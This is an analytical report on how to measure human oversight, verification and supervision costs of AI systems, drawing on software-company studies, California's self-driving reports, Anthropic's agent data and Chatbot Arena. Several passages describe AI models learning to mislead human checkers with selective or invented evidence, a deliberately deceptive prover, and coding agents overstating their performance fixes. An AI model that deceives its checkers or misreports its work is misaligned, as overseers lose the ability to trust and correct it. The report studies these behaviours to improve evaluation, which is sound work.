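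Neither method shows whether people can cope with the cases they receive. Suppose an insurer's agent hands over 100 claims a day and each takes an adjuster 12 minutes to review properly. One adjuster working an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The claims are also likely to be harder than average, and the adjuster may be out of practice if the agent handles all the ordinary ones. A confidence-target score gives the agent zero for each hand-over, whether the adjuster then settles the claim correctly or approves it without reading it. The simulated experts in deferral research don't show the effect of overload, because they stay 94% accurate however many cases they receive. To measure it, evaluators would have to score the final decision and limit the hours available for review.

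### Left alone for longer

Rewarding abstention does not give developers a lasting reason to keep people involved. A correct answer always earns more than an abstention, so the highest score goes to a system that never needs help. Even a system that still needs help is easier to leave unattended if it can flag the tasks it is likely to fail. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks. If its confidence doesn't indicate which ten it failed, a person has to check all 100. If it flags 15 tasks that include nine of the ten failures, the person can handle those and ignore the rest. Of the 85 unattended tasks, 84 are correct, or 98.8%. That is above the 98% that METR considers necessary for automating some work, even though the agent has not become any better at the tasks.

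A system that learns to defer hands a case to a person only when the person's advantage over the machine is worth the cost. As the machine improves or wages rise, fewer cases go to people, and eventually none may. There could be a limit to how rarely an agent can safely ask for help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking in proportion to the time they work or risk catastrophe. Even when agents no longer need help with facts, they may still need to ask what the user wants, because the user may not have told anyone or even decided yet. But answering such a question might take the user only a minute, and the agent could then work alone for hours.

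## The human cost of checking an output

After an agent has worked alone for hours, someone still has to check whether the result is right. Verification cost is the human time or money this check takes, not including approvals that people give while the system is working. Two systems with the same completion rate can therefore differ greatly in value to whoever checks their work.

### The break-even point

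Suppose a person could do a task by hand in h minutes. With AI, the person spends v minutes checking the output and, if it is no good, another r minutes redoing the work. If the output is good with probability p, AI saves time when

v + (1 − p)r < h

Suppose an AI gets a 60-minute task right 80% of the time, and redoing the task after an error takes the full 60 minutes. If checking the output takes 15 minutes, the person spends an average of 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, less than half the time the task takes by hand. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the AI.

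When redoing the task takes as long as doing it by hand, the condition becomes v/h < p. Checking time as a fraction of manual time must be less than the AI's success rate, which here means checking must take less than 48 minutes. The fraction v/h varies widely between tasks. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but a lawyer may have to read a long contract to be sure that a summary of it omits nothing important.

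The formula assumes that the checker notices every bad output. Let d be the share of bad outputs the checker catches, and L the eventual cost of a missed one, in minutes. AI then pays when

v + (1 − p)dr + (1 − p)(1 − d)L < h

If the checker in the first example catches only three-quarters of the bad outputs, checking and redoing take an average of 24 minutes instead of 27, because nobody redoes the bad outputs the checker missed. This looks like an improvement if only the time spent on the task is measured, but 5% of the finished work now contains an error. If each error takes 12 hours to fix later, that adds an average of 36 minutes per task, and the AI saves no time.

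People also make mistakes when they work by hand, so a fair comparison adds the time those mistakes waste to the right-hand side. If 5% of the manual work would have contained equally time-consuming errors, the two losses cancel out and the AI still saves 36 minutes.

### What remained of GPT-5's speed-up

OpenAI made a calculation of this kind for GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared each model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

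On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as the professional. The researchers considered an expert who reviews the model's work and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough, and another who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

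| Model | Share of work good enough | Speed-up, model's time only | Speed-up, one attempt with review | Speed-up, repeated attempts with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI. GPT-4o was the fastest model, but an expert who kept asking it for new attempts would have taken more than twice as long as one working without AI. Reviewing an output takes 27% of the time needed to do the task manually, so a model saves time only if more than about 27% of its outputs are good enough, and o4-mini is barely above that threshold.

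These models are now old, and newer ones would do better. But even a model as fast as GPT-5 whose work was always good enough would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the work. For a tenfold speed-up, the review would have to take about 36 minutes.

The estimate may understate the speed-up because it assumes a full redo whenever the human's version was better, although many of the models' losing versions were usable. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If people redid only those, the speed-up from a single attempt would be about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that professionals would get quicker at reviewing and adjust their instructions after a failure, and that human work often needs review too.

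Other simplifications favour the models. The instructions contained everything the model needed to know, but the formula leaves out the time it takes to write them. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were less than half as long. The repeated-attempts column is calculated as if each attempt were independent, whereas agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. The graders could also compare the model's work with a professional's finished version, which someone checking AI work in an office wouldn't have. Even so, two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

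The formula also leaves out L, the cost of missed errors. The researchers acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud, can be disproportionately expensive. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic. These made up nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, so an expert who reviewed 50 pieces of its work could expect to find one.

### More code than people can review

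Software companies provide the best evidence of how much time and effort checking takes, because their systems log every change. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before merging it into the product. For the Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed 300 million logged events from 2021 to March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they worked out when each company adopted coding agents, then compared the before-and-after changes at companies that adopted them at different times.

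After adoption, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but companies did not complete significantly more of the features and other tasks in their project-tracking software. According to UA.News, those tasks didn't become larger or more complex, which might otherwise have explained the result. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often.

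If 23% more requests arrive and each stays open 49% longer, about 83% more are open at any moment. Requests probably spend most of that time waiting, so the rise in merge time doesn't show how many more hours people spent reviewing. The share of employees who reviewed code is a closer measure of labour, and it rose by 14%. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to ease if AI code improves enough to need less review, but their data show no sign of this yet.

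*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks at one company in more detail, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI, within a year. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers submitted 44.3 pull requests each, up from 21.2 per month before the order. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

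The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. On these figures, people commented on more pull requests in total, but the number that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author.

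Despite this thinner review, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reversals don't capture security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests in general, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs came from old code or new AI code. The company's target metric, merged pull requests, did not capture the change in how people reviewed code.

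Pull requests for new features more than doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, which seems to conflict with the other study's findings on output. But a pull request is only part of a feature, and the researchers had no project-tracking data to show how many features the company finished. The company also gave developers unlimited AI use and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues therefore regard their result as an upper limit on what companies can expect.

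A third study, the one IT Brew described, measured both developers' output and how much people used the resulting apps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub activity of over 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. They estimate that commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with autonomous agents. For autonomous agents, the estimated increase was only 50% in the number of projects and 30% in software releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

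They summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula, with AI output A and human effort H given equal weight, it implies

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI output and human effort both start at 1, doubling AI output while human effort stays the same raises final output Y by only 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise Y by no more than 26%. These figures assume equal weights for illustration, and different weights would change the limit.

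Reviewing is only part of the human effort in these studies. People also test software, decide what to build and approve releases. Customers also may not want more apps. Together, the three studies are strong evidence that faster writing moves work to later stages. They provide much less evidence on how many minutes it takes to check each output, which a verification score would have to measure.

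### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can try to reduce the time people spend checking outputs by training models to write more clearly. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to reach the right answer to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow. They therefore trained two models against each other. The smaller one, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The larger one, the prover, earned rewards for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions in the other. The verifier then learned from the new solutions, and the process repeated.

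As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model's verdicts. They became worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions. The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

Whether legibility is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how long people spend checking outputs and redoing the wrong ones. Suppose one model gets a 60-minute task right 90% of the time but its output takes 30 minutes to check, while a more legible model gets it right 80% of the time and its output takes 10 minutes. If people catch every error and redo those tasks by hand, they spend 36 minutes on average with the first model and 22 with the second. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank the first model higher. The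 method for making outputs more legible is harder to use outside mathematics, however, because its verifier has to be trained on many problems with known answers.

Training a model to win people's approval can make its errors harder for them to catch. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects checking. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that they had succeeded. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

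The models were not asked to deceive people, but they learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some faulty programs passed all the tests that the human checkers wrote. A score based only on how quickly people approved an output would reward these behaviors.

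### Why checkers miss errors

People often miss a model's errors even when nobody has trained it to convince them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and someone who knows that a system is usually right starts out believing its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and asked them to judge its answers in fields they didn't know well.

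In the first study, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with a version of GPT-4 that was known to get 75% of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. When a model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a three-point drop in people's accuracy on its correct answers cancels a nine-point gain on its mistakes.

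In the second study, participants could search the internet to check the model's longer answers, and some also received research guidance from the model. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, so time spent checking is a poor sign of how well someone has checked.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On its factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because people talked longer about harder questions. The researchers suggest that much of the success came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This simple strategy improves on the model alone only as long as people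 know things the model doesn't.

Both new studies used a 2023 model and people without specialist knowledge, so they may overstate the problem for experienced reviewers. But according to research cited by Recchia and colleagues, mental overload makes people more inclined to trust a machine, and the reviewers at He's company had twice as many pull requests as before.

Experienced reviewers miss a lot too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined changes that coding agents had submitted to make software run faster, and tested some of them by running them. Of 30 that the projects' maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the speedup the agent claimed, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Nearly half of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

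The maintainers' judgment still had some value, since only 6 of 23 claims they had rejected held up. They also had little evidence to judge by, because only 11% of the agents' performance fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. The samples are small, and Qi and colleagues ran the rejected changes only three times each, mostly on test workloads that agents had built. But counting merges would have treated all 30 accepted changes as successes.

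### How to score verifiability

The most direct measure is the time a person takes to reach a correct verdict. Evaluators would give checkers an unlabelled mixture of good and bad outputs from the system, then record each verdict and how long it took. They would need to know the right verdicts in advance, perhaps from a panel of specialists with no time limit. They would also have to choose checkers who resemble the system's users, because an accountant and a student would need very different amounts of time to check the same tax return.

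A single score should combine time and missed errors, because either can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose two systems both get a 60-minute task right 80% of the time. People check the first system's work in 10 minutes and catch 60% of its bad outputs. They take 20 minutes to check the second system's work but catch 95%. Including the time to redo the bad outputs they catch, people spend an average of 17 minutes per task with the first system and 31 with the second. The first is nearly twice as fast, but people miss eight bad outputs in every 100 tasks, compared with one for the second. If each missed error leads to more than about three and a half hours of lost time, the second system is the better choice.

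Evaluators can estimate the share of errors caught by planting some themselves, for example by changing a figure in a financial report. Planted errors are easy to make, and the evaluator knows where they are, but they may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, which tend to be plausible. The Wen experiment suggests that training can remove the familiar kinds of mistake first. A test also needs many planted errors. If checkers catch 15 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Some outputs must contain no errors, or a checker could get full marks by rejecting everything.

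A third possible score is the share of factual claims that a reader can trace to a source. The source would have to support the claim, because a model can easily cite a real document for a false statement. Even then, a developer could raise the score by padding answers with obvious, cited facts, which would give the reader more to check. The score also wouldn't show whether an answer had left out something important.

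Machine-checked proofs reduce human effort the most. The system writes its argument in a formal language, and a separate program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A person then needs to check only that the formal statement matches what was intended. That can still take skill, because a program could provably meet its specification and still sort a list in the wrong order if someone specified the wrong order. Most office work, such as writing a marketing plan, has no formal specification, so nobody can prove that the result is good.

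### Checks that need no person

Cheap automatic checks also make it easier to do without people. Suppose an agent gets a task right 80% of the time, and an automatic test passes all its correct results and catches 95% of the faulty ones. The agent can keep trying until something passes. If each attempt is independent, the share of its accepted results that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

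which comes to 98.8%, with no human checking at all. The same test could also serve as a grader in training. At He's company, AI review spread to most pull requests while human review declined. Demirer gave managers similar advice in an interview with MIT Sloan, telling them to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can take that over.

Scoring systems on how long people take to reach a correct verdict about an output gives developers a reason to provide clear explanations and well-organised evidence, which help only if someone reads them. To keep that incentive, evaluators could run all the automatic checks first and then measure how quickly and accurately people judge what is left.

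As with deferral, this incentive weakens as systems improve. Checking is worth its cost only when

v < (1 − p)d(L − r)

In the first example, the checker catches three-quarters of bad outputs and each error wastes 12 hours. The check takes 15 minutes, but it would be worth doing even if it took up to 99. If the system gets 99% of tasks right instead of 80%, the check is worth doing only if it takes no more than about five minutes. An employer would then save money by skipping the 15-minute check, unless the harm from a missed error was much greater or fell on someone else.

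## Counting the supervision a task needs

People also spend time on an AI system before it has finished anything they could check. They approve its next step, answer its questions, watch for trouble and correct its course. This attention is the oversight burden, and evaluators can count it in several ways:

- interventions per task
- approvals the system requests
- human minutes per completed task
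- the share of successful tasks that needed a correction along the way

Minutes are the most informative of these, because they include the cost of each interruption. If an average task needs n interventions of m minutes each, plus w minutes of watching, and the system completes a share s of its tasks, the burden per completed task is

B = (nm + w) / s

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks and need two minutes of watching per task. The first also needs four one-minute interventions per task, so B is 7.5 minutes. The second needs two five-minute interventions, so B is 15 minutes. Counting interventions would rank the second agent higher, although it takes twice as much of a person's time.

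In September 2026, OpenAI said that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This is a useful correction to the success rate alone, but it doesn't distinguish between a person typing one sentence and a person spending an hour debugging.

### More or fewer?

Using any of these counts as a progress metric requires deciding whether a higher or lower number is better. If fewer interventions are better, a system that never involves anyone gets the top score, so the metric in effect measures unattended completion. It also penalises an agent that stops to ask before deleting a database. If more interventions are better, an agent can raise its score by repeatedly forgetting where the files are and asking again.

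The count also mixes events with opposite meanings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why people interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in 500,000 cases. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had already received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. For an assistive tool, the last two groups are closer to successes than to failures.

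### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide a long record of what happens when a regulator publishes an intervention count. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report every "disengagement". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says a disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode switched off because of a detected failure, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with no driver, it meant turning the technology off for the safety of the occupants or the public.

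The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited Waymo's 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles, as evidence that the cars still needed drivers.

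A comparison would have failed partly because the number of disengagements depended on the driver as well as the car. Suppose a car misjudges ten situations in 10,000 miles. A cautious driver who takes over in all ten, and in 20 harmless situations, records 30 disengagements. A bolder driver who takes over in only four of the ten records four, even though that test is less safe. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them purely out of caution.

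Companies also described these events in their own words because the DMV supplied no standard categories of cause. Only 4% of the reports in those two years contained a distinct description. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review covered 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. Its researchers discarded about 147,000 of them, all from two companies that had recorded every human takeover as "operator takeover". Those two companies accounted for 92% of the events, so the statewide average of 4.35 disengagements per 100 miles was representative of almost no other company.

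The reports may have changed how companies tested, though most of the evidence comes from company executives. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that counting takeovers pushed companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists. Cruise had its own reasons to dislike the reports, but the incentive is real, because a car can go more miles between takeovers in a quiet suburb than in a city centre. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait slightly longer before taking over. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* instead recommends telling drivers to disengage if anything seems at all scary, and argues that a metric shouldn't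 penalise them for it.

The count also stopped covering the most advanced cars, because companies had to report disengagements during testing but not once they had a permit for commercial deployment. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, which SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes mainly to Waymo moving from testing to deployment. A statewide average could therefore have worsened because it no longer included the best cars.

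### What California counts now

Khan and colleagues thought that standard categories could make the reports more consistent, but California abolished the reports instead. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the industry collectively opposed expanding them and no longer considered disengagements a meaningful measure of safety. The DMV agreed and adopted new rules in April 2026, some effective immediately and others over the following months (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

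| Event or quantity | What companies must report | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | On roads with limits of 35 mph or more, the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Yes | No |
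| Crashes and total miles | All crashes covered by the federal format, and miles travelled | Yes | Yes |

These events are harder to shape through instructions to drivers. A hard-braking threshold is the same for every company, and an immobilisation report includes how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A takeover made only out of caution would no longer seem to count, since the driver must be responding to a malfunction. That removes the penalty for careful drivers, but it may hide cases where the software worked as designed and was still about to do something dangerous.

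Neither set of rules counts all the human help a car receives. A remote assistant can suggest a way around an obstacle, for example, while the car keeps control of the driving, without causing a disengagement or immobilisation. The DMV can ask companies about this help, but it isn't among the routine measures in the table, so a car with a clean record may still depend on remote assistants.

### How people supervise coding agents

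Claude Code's default settings ask the user to approve each action, though users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. New users stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced ones in about 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

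A metric based on approvals would therefore show supervision declining with experience, and one based on interruptions would show it rising. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder viewed the same finding less favorably, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Some of the change may also arise because people who use a tool 750 times probably trusted it more to begin with.

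The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per minute of the agent's work. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns that last one minute each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns that last two minutes each. The experienced user interrupts more often per turn but slightly less often per minute, with 4.5 interruptions per 100 minutes compared with the new user's 5.

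Inside Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures suggest that people intervened less because they had less need to, which the drop in interventions alone could not have established. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A classifier detected some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected a human who wasn't there.

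### The augmentation share and its opposite

The Economic Index, Anthropic's regular study of how people use its models, counts styles of work rather than interventions. The January 2026 edition classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, refines a task over several exchanges or gets feedback. Just over half of conversations on Claude.ai counted as augmentation, in line with the 52% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Most use was still automated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

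The fact that most chat use is augmentation therefore doesn't show that most of Claude's work is assistive. If people move their automated tasks from chat to a coding agent, augmentation's share of chat rises even though nobody has become more involved, much as California's test data changed when Waymo's cars were no longer included. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

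That edition also rates how much people leave to Claude in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Most of the gap remained when the products used the same model, so a model's supervision score may largely reflect the product it is used in.

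Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

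When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, the index rises because a person is directing less of it. Anthropic presents the rise as information about how fast AI development is moving and how close it is to systems that build their successors unaided. An investor could read it as an achievement. The index doesn't measure whether the researchers do better work or how much time they spend supervising.

It also relies heavily on Claude's judgment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages from July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated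 work is risky and that other laboratories have no standard method for publishing comparable figures.

People now do little of the oversight directly, according to the accompanying data. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. Since it flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, people received roughly one in every one to two million through this channel. The researchers who assigned the work may also have watched their own agents, but a low count of human interventions here would partly mean that other AI systems were intervening instead.

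### Why an approval proves little

A log of approvals shows that someone clicked a button, but not how carefully they checked what they approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Similarly, reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied approved more code without comment when their workload doubled.

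Reliable systems make this worse through automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 approvals and two of the actions would do harm. An attentive person approves 998, while someone who clicks without reading approves all 1,000. Their approval rates are almost identical and get closer as the agent improves, so an employer couldn't use them to tell which person was supervising.

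Like an approval, a driver's presence in a partly automated car is useful only if the driver is paying attention. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US congressional committee that vehicles with poor driver monitoring and badly designed interfaces are prone to causing injury and death.

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this conclusion, but its data support it, as does the fatigue of people who have to approve many actions. Whatever form of oversight the law requires, evaluators need to test whether the supervisor can notice a problem and stop it in time.

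### Fixing the supervision and scoring the work

Evaluators can give every system the same amount of human attention, so that they don't have to decide whether more or fewer interventions are better. They would then score the quality of the finished work and the share of errors the supervisor catches before those errors take effect. As in tests of finished work, evaluators could plant some of the errors, which here would be harmful actions in a safe test environment.

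Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, with a supervisor who has five minutes per task and corrects every error they catch.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | 1 | 3 |
| Tasks with an error | 20 | 30 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 8 | 27 |
| Tasks correct at the end | 88 | 97 |

Agent A makes fewer errors and needs fewer interventions, but its supervisor misses most of its mistakes. Agent B might explain its plan before acting, or pause at the steps where a mistake would matter. Agent B wins under this scoring, although ranking agents by fewest interventions would put it last. Needless questions wouldn't help it, because they would use up the five minutes.

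Which agent performs better can depend on how much supervision the test allows. Without supervision, Agent A gets 80 tasks right and Agent B gets 70, but supervision could reverse that order. Evaluators should therefore test at several levels of supervision, which amounts to measuring the production function f(K, L) at different values of L. The levels also need to match real workloads, since a supervisor with 500 tasks a day has only about a minute for each.

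This method doesn't guarantee people a role either, since a flawless system would still score best. But a developer doesn't get a higher score for cutting human attention below the level being tested, and can raise the score by making the remaining errors easier to catch.

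## What happened when human preference became a leaderboard

AI companies have already adopted one score that depends on human judgment. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The website asks visitors which of two AI answers they prefer and ranks models by the votes. The project later became a company called LMArena, since renamed Arena. Its history is the best available evidence of what happens when AI companies compete on a human-judged score.

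### From votes to a rating

A visitor types any question or request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a tie or rating both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they ask for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to score to the same standard.

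A simple win rate would flatter models that faced weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site picks the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 in 64% of votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. A 17-point lead corresponds to only 52%.

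Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any model's probability of beating another. The ratings therefore don't measure whether any of the answers were good. If voters became more demanding of every model equally, the leaderboard might not change.

### Why it spread

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. They were unpaid, but in return they could use more than 50 models for free. Uplift trials, by contrast, have to recruit new participants for every model.

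The votes also solved a problem with ordinary benchmarks, which need an answer key. No key exists for a request to make an email sound friendlier, but people can still say which version they prefer. Visitors kept bringing new questions, so models could not just memorise the test. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which gave the ranking some scientific credibility. The votes also produced a single number that a company could put in a launch announcement.

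### What the audit found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, known as battles, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

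"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates because the researchers identified each version's developer by asking the model who had made it, which TechCrunch notes isn't foolproof.

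Large developers also received more data. A developer that hosts its own model can record the visitor's prompt each time the model takes part in a battle. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Past prompts are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

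To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of that data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
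|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, while its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. They may be right, but a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well a model answers open questions, so some of the gain could be real.

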